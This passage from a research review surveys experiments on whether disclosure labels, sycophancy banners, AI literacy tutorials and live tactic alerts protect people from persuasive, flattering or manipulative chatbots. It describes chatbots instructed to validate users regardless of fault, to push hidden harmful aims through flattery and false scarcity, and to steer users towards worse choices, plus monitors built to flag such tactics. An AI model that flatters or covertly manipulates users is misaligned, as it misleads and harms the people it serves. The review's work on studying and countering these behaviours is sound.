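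In its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), the European Commission says that helping people recognise AI should reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The experiments support the claim about deception, since a chatbot that cannot pose as a human loses whatever advantage the pretence would have given it, which may be considerable on health topics. The experiments do not support the idea that identity labels make an AI advocate less persuasive when it is already open about being an AI.

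A different EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), comes closer to disclosing intent. It covers political advertising and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, political advertisements must carry a clear label, show who paid for them and how much they cost, and give further information if the advertiser used targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model for persuasive AI, though they say it does not govern chatbots. That may be open to argument, because the definition quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's guide, *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), includes messages that political actors spread "by any means", which could include messages from a party's own chatbot.

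Even if the regulation did apply, revealing the sponsor and the cost would not tell users what instructions the chatbot had. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent and instructions to the identity notice that the AI Act already requires. Because the organisation writing the disclosure could be dishonest, they want it to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to compare the notice with the chatbot's actual instructions, since a campaign could otherwise disclose harmless instructions and use different ones.

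## Experiments on warnings about flattery and biased writing help

Telling people that a political chatbot has instructions to persuade them can halve its effect. Warnings have done less against writing assistants that suggest one-sided sentences and chatbots that take the user's side, whose influence doesn't look like argument. The experiments on both found no reliable reduction in the AI's influence, though most of them don't rule out a modest one.

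### Autocomplete with a bias

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the experiment that started this line of research. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that favoured one answer were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph supporting that answer, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

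Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this to other issues and added warnings. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should vote or whether the death penalty should be illegal. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one writer typed "In my view," and the assistant offered to finish the sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment and should be illegal. Other participants wrote without help.

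Afterwards everyone rated their position from 1 to 5. People who had used the biased assistant stood almost half a point closer to its side than people who had not. Half a point is an eighth of the distance between 1 and 5, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale, so a few suggested phrases had roughly the effect of a conversation with a persuasive political chatbot. (The questions and issues differ, so the match is only approximate.)

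Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or that their views had changed. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Another group read the suggestions as fixed text instead of receiving them while writing, and their attitudes moved less. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put the views it suggests into their own essays. But Science News reports that even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's side, which suggests that seeing the phrases was enough to have some influence. Those people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

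Neither warning writers about the bias beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both methods had worked against misinformation. Science News likens the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such a notice gives a writer less information than a card that says which side the AI is on.

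The warnings may still have had some effect. Suppose an experiment compares 300 warned writers with 300 unwarned ones, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.3 points, which is more than half of the assistant's effect. The experiment could easily fail to detect a warning that halved the assistant's influence.

Correcting the bias through a debriefing was a harder task than preventing it with a warning, because writers heard about the bias only after they had made the argument themselves. To correct for it, they would have had to know what they would have thought without the assistant. Mor Naaman, another member of the team, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That habit at least leaves a record to compare with, although these experiments did not test it.

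### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

A writing assistant can push people towards a view they did not hold, whereas a sycophantic chatbot confirms the view they already had. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 2,610 participants brought disputes about things like excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business, and discussed them over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

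Some participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three above the chat throughout:

- An AI-only banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- A sycophancy banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- A harm banner repeated that warning and said that such agreement had been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

The AI-only banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two explicit banners slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Both reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18. People who saw these banners were also slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but they felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner.

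The researchers then asked people how right they had been, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval. If a banner protected people, its effect would be negative in the middle column and positive in the right column.

| Banner | Sense of being in the right | Wish to repair the conflict |
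|---|---|---|
| AI only | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of the six effects is statistically significant. However, before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had set a stricter standard for concluding that a banner made no meaningful difference. The effect's interval had to end below 0.15 in the protective direction. Only the effects of the AI-only banner and the harm banner on the wish to repair clearly meet this standard. The AI-only banner's interval for the sense of being right ends at 0.15 after rounding, so it is unclear whether that effect meets it. The other three intervals end between 0.17 and 0.20.

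By the researchers' own rule, the experiment therefore does not show that the explicit banners had no effect on people's sense of being right. The researchers correctly write in their abstract that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence, but their later statement that warning labels "do not reduce" susceptibility is stronger than the data support.

### How much influence there was to remove

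Everyone in the banner experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, and no comparison group talked to a more impartial one. Nobody can therefore calculate from this experiment how much influence the flattery had, or what percentage of that influence a banner removed.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much sycophancy affects people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people discussed a past conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not automatically endorse what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals imply that these differences are about 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations.

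If flattery was equally powerful in the banner experiment, the explicit banners removed about a seventh of its effect on people's sense of being right, and at most about a third. The sycophancy banner removed an estimated quarter of its effect on people's willingness to make amends, and at most about two-thirds. The threshold of 0.15 therefore looks high, since a banner could have restored half of that lost willingness and still counted as having no meaningful effect.

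These percentages depend on a comparison between separate experiments and on the assumption that the second chatbot was neutral. That assumption may be wrong, because Cheng and colleagues found that this chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view more often, which may have made some people less convinced that they were right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two influences by comparing an AI that affirms users with one that stays impartial, and in two of its studies also with one that challenges them. A banner experiment that included a group using an impartial AI would show how much of the influence the warning removes.

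The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. The researchers also tested 11 leading models of the time on Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

An AI can be sycophantic without leaving people more entrenched, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot with no special instructions was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it brought people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence. If a warning led people to ignore a chatbot like the one with no special instructions, their answers could get worse.

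### The gap between ratings and influence

Ibrahim and colleagues describe their result as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how much it influences them. Their experiment's evidence for this gap is weaker than it first appears. The explicit banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the change in objectivity is statistically significant, but the effects are almost the same size. Pooling the two explicit banners gives a p-value of roughly 0.08 for the sense of being right, so a small protective effect is quite possible. The gap is clearer for the wish to repair, at least with the harm banner.

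Even without a warning, people's ratings of an AI can differ from its influence on them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three issues, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they changed their opinions at similar rates across all four. With around 50 people per version, the study could have detected only a large difference. People's confidence did fall more often after talking to the accuracy-first version than after talking to the one with no special instructions.

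The ratings were also a poor guide to quality. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers to factual questions, the ordinary version was right 59.6% of the time and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants in the discussions rated the two about equally for trust, respect and satisfaction. A company that judged a warning by its effect on such ratings would learn little about whether the warning protects anyone.

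### How different political argument is

Warnings do better in politics than against flattery, where they fail. The intent disclosure tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. That is clearly larger than the banner's effect on people's sense of being right, because it falls outside the range consistent with the banner experiment.

The explicit flattery banners do, however, appear to have worked about as well as a vaguer political warning. The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points in one study and 3.2 in the other. If answers there varied as much as in the British experiment, where the standard deviation was about 27 points, those reductions equal 0.07 and 0.12 standard deviations. The banners' effects on the sense of being right were 0.08 and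 0.09.

The political warning looks stronger for two reasons. Researchers asked for people's attitudes before and after the chat, which gives a more precise estimate than the single rating in the banner experiment. The political chat also had less influence to begin with, so a similar reduction removed a larger share of that influence.

The wording also matters. The British card quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, while the flattery banners warned only that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong. They didn't disclose that it had been told to take the user's side every time, so the equivalent of an intent disclosure remains untested against flattery.

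Some evidence suggests that the topic of conversation does not explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) as showing that warning labels do not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If that finding holds up, people are not especially protected when they discuss politics with a chatbot that agrees with them.

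### Why warnings might fail here

The most obvious explanation is that the AI agrees with the user. Warned people protect themselves largely by thinking of counterarguments, and they have little reason to do that when the AI supports them. In the American political studies, by contrast, the AI usually argued against the participant's first answer.

Some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already supported the policy that the chatbot was promoting, but the researchers found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on prior support. That counts only slightly against agreement as the explanation, because giving a supporter more facts about a tax is very different from telling a person they treated their sister fairly. Agreement cannot explain the autocomplete result. The assistant always favored the same side, so it must have disagreed with many of the writers, and warnings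 did not help them.

Perhaps people instead need to see an AI as an opponent before they resist its influence. A campaign chatbot's purpose conflicts with the user's wish to decide freely, and DiGiuseppe and Robison weakened an AI's influence by presenting it as politically hostile. But a sentence completion or a sympathetic reply seems to serve only the user. A direct test would keep the flattery the same and vary the stated motive, for instance by telling some users that agreement keeps customers coming back. None of these studies did this.

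People who use autocomplete write the words themselves, or at least accept them, and may then treat them as their own opinion. Of the proposed explanations, only this one is supported by a direct experimental comparison, in which suggestions had more influence during writing than as fixed text. But the comparison shows why autocomplete persuades, not why warnings fail against it. To test that, researchers would have to give the same warning to people who write with the assistant and to people who only read its suggestions, and see whether it protects the readers better.

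People may also accept that chatbots flatter but still believe that they earned the praise this time. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility and connect it with the tendency to think that a bias affects only other people. Steve Rathje and colleagues had earlier written of people's "blindness" to sycophantic AI, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

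Sagarin and colleagues overcame a similar belief about advertising by showing students that a fake expert had fooled them. A similar demonstration is possible with a flattering chatbot. One automated test that Naveed and Fain used gives a model both sides' accounts of the same quarrel and counts how often it sides with whoever is writing. Users could try this with their own dispute by retelling it as the other person would and watching the chatbot change sides. The banner experiment did not include a demonstration of this kind.

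Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest an emotional explanation, in which the chatbot's influence comes from making people feel understood, while a banner changes what they think of the chatbot. Their data fit this, because the banner did not change how understood people felt. They also cite research on human flattery in which compliments affected behaviour even when people recognised them as insincere. But the experiment only measured the feeling. To show that the influence comes from it, researchers would need to make a chatbot equally agreeable but colder and see whether its effect shrinks.

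Another, simpler possibility is that the warning doesn't give users the information they lack. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. Someone warned that a chatbot may be too agreeable still hasn't heard the other side of the quarrel, and has no other account to rely on. The bookshop chatbots also left users with only part of the information when they neglected the unsponsored books.

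### Whether a perfectly rational user would be safe

Some of the remaining influence may not come from errors in users' reasoning. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a chatbot's agreement can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly into confident false beliefs. Warning the simulated users did not solve the problem, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*.

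A simpler, invented example shows how a warned user can reason correctly and still be misled. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right in a quarrel. She believes that a candid chatbot would side with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong, whereas a flatterer would side with her every time. The chatbot takes her side. How sure she should now be depends on what she thinks of it:

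| Her view of the chatbot | Chance that she was right, after it agrees |
|---|---|
| Certainly candid | 80% |
| Equally likely to be candid or a flatterer | 60% |
| Certainly a flatterer | 50% |

A banner that says the chatbot "may" flatter puts her in the middle row, where she moves 10 points towards her own side. If the chatbot is in fact a flatterer, no evidence supports that shift. A notice saying that it always takes the user's side would have kept her at 50%.

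But even the vague warning in this example cuts the chatbot's influence by two-thirds, from 30 points to 10. The real banners seem to have reduced the effect on people's sense of being right by far less. Reasonable uncertainty about the chatbot may explain why a warning doesn't protect people completely, but it doesn't explain why the banners protected them so little.

### Notices in state law

Legislators have taken up warning labels, though no one has yet shown that they work against flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and New York's S9051B on AI companions and minors as examples of measures that consider such labels. They say that recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on disclosing that the system is an AI. The banner with that disclosure was the only one of the three that had no effect, even on people's opinion of the chatbot.

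The result may not carry over to the people these measures are mainly meant to protect. The participants were paid volunteers, mostly between 25 and 44, who had eight turns with a chatbot they had not used before. A teenager who talks to the same companion chatbot every night may respond differently to a notice, and could stop paying attention to it after the first week.

New York's bill goes beyond notices and, according to its official title, prohibits AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Such a rule could change the chatbot's behaviour instead of asking users to correct for it. The available figures support this approach. Replacing the sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one lowered people's sense of being right by about one point out of seven in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, while the best banner lowered it by about 0.15. Ibrahim and colleagues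 suggest chatbots that offer several perspectives or ask questions before giving a verdict. Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate, because Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

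## Experiments on AI literacy lessons and live tactic alerts

A banner can warn people that a chatbot may mislead them, but it teaches them little about how. To teach people more, researchers have also tested lessons about AI given before a conversation and alerts that name a chatbot's tactics as it uses them. Each has reduced AI's influence in at least one experiment. It is less clear whether the knowledge itself protected people, because the lessons and alerts also made them more wary.

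### LLMimic: playing a model in training

The tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, named LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes. Players go through three stages of a language model's training:

1. **Prediction.** Players choose the next word in a text from several candidates. Some of the texts contain gender stereotypes or manipulative language, which shows how a model can absorb both.
2. **Imitation.** Players answer questions by following sample answers. In one task they produce messages about losing weight that rely on logic and credibility.
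3. **Feedback.** Players pick the better of two acceptable replies. This stage demonstrates how models persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

After each choice, the player's score changes and a short note explains the idea behind the question, such as why models make things up.

The researchers randomly assigned people to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed data from 274 participants. Each participant then interacted with one of three persuaders, all built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a New York hotel and promoted some as "Featured". The researchers told participants to treat the money as real, but participants knew that nobody would collect it.

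| Scenario | Did what the AI wanted, after the video | Did what the AI wanted, after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money with no cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjusting for the scenario and for people's backgrounds, LLMimic players had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI tried to persuade them to do (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = .045). The difference was in the same direction in every scenario but was not statistically significant in any of them alone.

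### Why 42% lower odds does not mean 42% fewer people

Odds are the number of people who said yes divided by the number who said no, whereas a probability divides by everyone. In the video group, 79 people said yes and 54 said no, so the odds were 1.46. In the LLMimic group, 68 said yes and 73 said no, so the odds were 0.93, or 36% lower before any adjustment. The share of people who said yes was only 19% lower, at 48.2% compared with 59.4% in the video group, a difference of 11 percentage points.

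The two measures are close only when few people comply. Applying the adjusted odds ratio of 0.58 to the video group's odds gives a compliance rate of about 46%, so even the adjusted result means roughly 23% fewer people were persuaded than in the video group, not 42% fewer.

The result is also fragile. Converted in the same way, the confidence interval covers compliance rates from 33% to 59% after LLMimic, and the video group's rate was 59%. By a rough calculation, comparing the two totals without adjustment gives a p-value of about .06. In the adjusted analysis, the p-value would probably have risen above .05 if a single LLMimic player had said yes instead of no.

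Adjusting for background is normal practice, and the researchers registered the study in advance, so the result deserves some weight. But experiments that barely reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, and a larger replication would probably find a smaller one.

### What LLMimic changed in people

Players rated their own AI literacy higher than video watchers rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70). The biggest gain was in being able to explain how AI learns from data. The groups barely differed on the two statements about noticing and preventing AI's influence on their decisions. People with higher literacy scores were no less likely to do what the AI pushed them to do.

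Trust in AI fell in both groups before they met the persuader, from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale after the video and from 5.13 to 4.70 after the LLMimic tutorial. Since trust fell by similar amounts, lower trust doesn't explain why LLMimic players resisted more. The researchers think trust fell because both the video and the tutorial covered AI's limitations.

The cause of the resistance is therefore unknown. LLMimic had players handle persuasive messages themselves, much as inoculation games do, and the history video had no equivalent. The content about persuasion may have mattered more than the content about training. But before meeting the persuader, both groups took a short quiz that asked whether language models can use a variety of strategies to persuade people. This gave the video group a small hint too, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

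LLMimic players do not seem to have simply refused everything. If people who paid nothing count as zero, players pledged an average of $49.71 to the charity, compared with $47.48 in the video group. They pledged an average of $11.31 to the chatbot with no cause, compared with $19.68 in the video group. This evidence is weak because the money was imaginary and only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot.

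### Lessons about AI's mistakes

Other lessons aim to stop people from accepting wrong answers. This problem differs slightly from advocacy, although a confident worked solution is also an argument for its conclusion.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

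| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who had the lesson accepted fewer wrong answers, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected significantly more correct answers (p = .025). Overall, they misjudged 43% of the solutions, compared with 38% for the other students.

This experiment is too small to show that such lessons are useless. A rough confidence interval for wrong solutions runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The lesson also contained advice on writing prompts, which could not help anyone looking at a fixed screenshot. However, Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, so the lesson failed even among students who spent longer on it.

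Puppart and Aru point out that short texts had worked in earlier experiments. In one by Chiang and Yin, a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. That warning told people when to doubt the AI. Someone who learns only that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes still has to work out which answers are wrong, which for a maths puzzle means solving it.

Longer teaching with a live chatbot looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop for middle-school students. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 students attended the two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models work and why they fail, including through sycophancy, and had students practise adding context and asking follow-up questions. In a science task afterwards, 59% of the trained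 students asked follow-up questions, compared with 28% of the others. The trained students were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct.

Lessons can also protect people by changing the advice they get from AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for survival in an emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice from the chatbot, because its advice repeated some of their errors.

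Everyone then watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. About half then learned specific countermeasures, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism, while the rest learned general prompting tips. After users learned the countermeasures, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position in its own ranking (odds ratio 0.26). But it repeated users' wrong items about as often as before, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment tests only what the countermeasures added to that knowledge.

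### Does knowing about AI already help?

If knowledge protects people, those who already know a lot about AI should be harder to sway. The evidence is mixed. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to rely on it more appropriately, less often accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar".

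Studies of persuasion show less evidence of protection. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports "some evidence" that knowledge of AI reduced the effect of a politically biased chatbot, but only one of four estimates for changes in opinion was significant (p = .01), and the others were far from significant (p = .27, .63 and .97). In the LLMimic experiment, neither experience with AI nor self-reported expertise reliably predicted who would do what the AI urged. Neither did correctly identifying the classic persuasion strategies, which about 61% of participants could do before the experiment began.

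All of these studies compare people who also differ in other ways. For example, clinicians who know machine learning may also know more about medicine, and so need the AI's advice less. The persuasion studies were small enough to miss a modest benefit. Still, they give no reason to expect the public to become resistant just by getting used to AI.

### DISARM: naming tactics during the conversation

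People have to remember a lesson and apply it later. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that explains a chatbot's tactics as the chatbot uses them.

The 488 American participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then picked a topic from the statements they believed least and felt least sure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on a personal matter, such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to push a harmful aim without revealing it. It might steer someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions, using tactics such as flattery, false scarcity or appeals to authority.

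About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, stating that it could be manipulative. A short tour then introduced the parts of the interface:

- **Tags** under the replies that used a tactic showed the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
- **Explanations** opened when the user clicked on a reply. They highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, described how it might work on the reader and revealed the hidden incentive behind it.
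- **A running summary** gave the share of replies that used a tactic and listed the tactics and incentives so far.

An earlier version had a detailed panel beside the chat, but the 12 volunteers who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it. DISARM reduced the increase by 12 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3 after adjustment for topic), or 78%. This reduction was nearly twice as large, in points, as the one from the British intent disclosure. People using DISARM were also less inclined to think the chatbot meant well (3.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale).

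The experiment had no neutral conversation to measure drift in ratings. Since people chose from topics on which they had given low ratings, both groups' ratings probably drifted upwards, which would make 78% an underestimate of DISARM's effect. If participants didn't want to look gullible, it could instead be an overestimate.

### What else the interface told people

Besides naming tactics, DISARM warned people that the chatbot might be manipulative and revealed the harmful incentives behind its advice. Someone who asks about savings and learns that the chatbot is steering them towards risky bets has good reason to ignore its advice, even if they can't recognise false scarcity.

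Those two disclosures could account for much of the effect. In the political experiments, an intent disclosure removed about half of a chatbot's influence. The one-paragraph warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* also removed about half, averaged across topics. Neither Smith and colleagues nor the LLMimic researchers gave any group a plain warning, so their experiments cannot show whether teaching people about tactics adds anything to such a warning. Smith and colleagues also tested the tags, explanations and summary only together, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which part protected people.

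DISARM may also have worked better because the chatbot was instructed to back off when a user resisted, unlike the GPT-4 that defended itself harder each time the consultants challenged it. If the alerts prompted people to object, their objections would have made the chatbot less forceful. A more persistent chatbot might have regained some of the influence it lost to the alerts.

### How people pushed back

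Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM users into 16 kinds of response, grouped into five broad categories. They then checked whether people who used a category more often had larger or smaller changes in belief. A positive correlation in the table means that people who used that category more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim.

| Response | Share of messages | Correlation with belief change |
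|---|---|---|
| Went along without resisting | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Disputed the content | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the chatbot | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | −0.08 |

People who disputed the content questioned its logic, explained why it didn't fit their circumstances or asked for evidence. Redirecting included asking for the other side, demanding specifics and ruling out a line of argument, as in "could you stop pushing the paid apps". People rarely challenged the chatbot's motives, even though the interface displayed them. They disputed the content about six times as often.

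The average conversation contained eight user messages, and people sent about three of them before the notice appeared, so the many messages that showed no resistance do not mean that people ignored the alerts. Because Smith and colleagues sorted only the messages of DISARM users, their figures do not show whether the alerts increased resistance.

The correlations also don't show which responses work. People who were never going to believe the chatbot probably objected more, and the chatbot had been told to give way to objections. The link with challenging motives was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the link with redirecting disappeared in a rank-based check.

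### Can software recognise the tactics?

DISARM's tags came from the chatbot. Before each reply, it planned which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and the interface displayed that plan. This let the researchers test the alerts without worrying about detection errors, but an operator who wants to manipulate people will not disclose the plan, and a chatbot that flatters because of its training may not have one.

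An independent tool would have to infer the tactics from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this by having two of the researchers and a language model label the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two judges each flag 80% of replies at random, they will agree on about 68% of them. If two judges who each flag 80% agree on 70%, kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

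The language model's agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance (0.010 to 0.106). The two researchers knew the tactics well but agreed with each other only moderately (0.352 to 0.486). This is a problem for lessons as well as software, because if experts with a list of tactics often disagree about which one a reply contains, ordinary users can't be expected to identify them reliably after a short course.

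Detection worked better in a study with cruder manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the language model Llama-3.3-70B to read a conversation and shows a barking cartoon dog when it finds one of five patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. The monitor agreed with the planned schedule of manipulative messages about 80% of the time (kappa of roughly 0.59).

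However, the manipulation was fairly easy to spot. For example, the researchers had told the manipulative chatbot to compliment the user's taste, and had told the monitor to look for hollow flattery. Even so, about a third of the monitor's alerts were for messages meant to be neutral, though human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such messages. The monitor also couldn't help much against political persuasion that relies on many facts, because none of the patterns it looks for covers a one-sided selection of accurate claims.

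### A briefing beforehand or an alert at the time

*AI Watchdog* also offers a direct comparison between teaching beforehand and help during the conversation. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulation at ten points, each followed by a decision. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| Help | Followed the steered advice | Flagged manipulative messages |
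|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced compliance relative to no help. The benefit was clearest when people chose between two real hotels and the chatbot promoted the one with the higher price and lower rating. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible alert.

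The experiment does not establish that alerts work better than briefings. The dismissible alert did 6.3 points better than the plain briefing, but with 30 people per group, a rough confidence interval runs from 4 points worse to 17 points better. The effects of both briefings were also fairly close to significant (p = .073), so a larger experiment might well find that briefings work.

The alert that required a written reply was meant to make people think harder, but it worked no better than the one they could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may compete for the attention people need to examine the message, but the difference between the two alerts was small enough to be due to chance.

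Again, how often people flagged manipulative messages was a poor guide to how well they resisted them. Four in five participants flagged none, and the alert group, which resisted most, flagged hardly more than the group without help. Some people in the alert group may have seen no reason to flag a message that the alert had already pointed out. If flags had been the only measure, the briefings would have ranked first and the alert's effect on choices would not have shown.

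Alerts and lessons also have different practical weaknesses. A lesson works with any chatbot and needs no software, but people have to remember it and recognise the tactic unaided, often while busy with something else. An alert points out the tactic for them, but only where someone has installed the software, which must read every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want such monitors to run on the user's device. They also want outsiders to audit the monitors, because a tool that comments on another AI's replies can steer people too.

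### A trial to separate knowledge from suspicion

Suspicion alone may not be enough to protect people. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes two experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people increasingly unreliable AI advice on classifying images. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Knowing the tactics should help more, because people can then tell which messages to doubt, but none of the experiments with alerts or lessons separates the effect of that knowledge from the effect of general wariness.

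A trial based on DISARM could. It would keep the chatbot's aim hidden from everyone and randomly assign people to one of four versions:

- no help
- a plain warning that the chatbot may be manipulative
- the same warning, plus accurate tactic labels
- the same warning, plus as many tactic labels placed on replies at random

If knowing the tactics protects people, the accurate labels should beat both the plain warning and the random labels. If the labels only keep people wary, the random ones should work as well as the accurate ones. Half of each group should talk to an honest chatbot instead, to test whether people also reject good advice.

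Such a trial would need roughly 565 people in each group facing the manipulative chatbot, compared with about 240 in the DISARM experiment, to detect a 4-point advantage for accurate labels over a plain warning. This estimate uses the standard deviation of belief changes in DISARM, which was about 24 points.

The same logic applies to lessons such as LLMimic. Researchers could teach one group to recognise false scarcity and give another an equally long general warning about AI persuasion. Both groups would then talk to a chatbot that uses either false scarcity or an untaught tactic such as flattery. The taught group should have an advantage mainly against false scarcity if they learned to recognise it, but about the same advantage against both tactics if the lesson only made them warier.

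## Follow-up studies of how long resistance lasts

Someone who takes a lesson on AI persuasion may not encounter a persuasive chatbot until weeks later, and may have forgotten much of the lesson by then. Follow-up studies of inoculation suggest that about half of the protection can disappear in the first week or so, and that the loss then slows. The effects of AI persuasion also fade, at a roughly similar speed.

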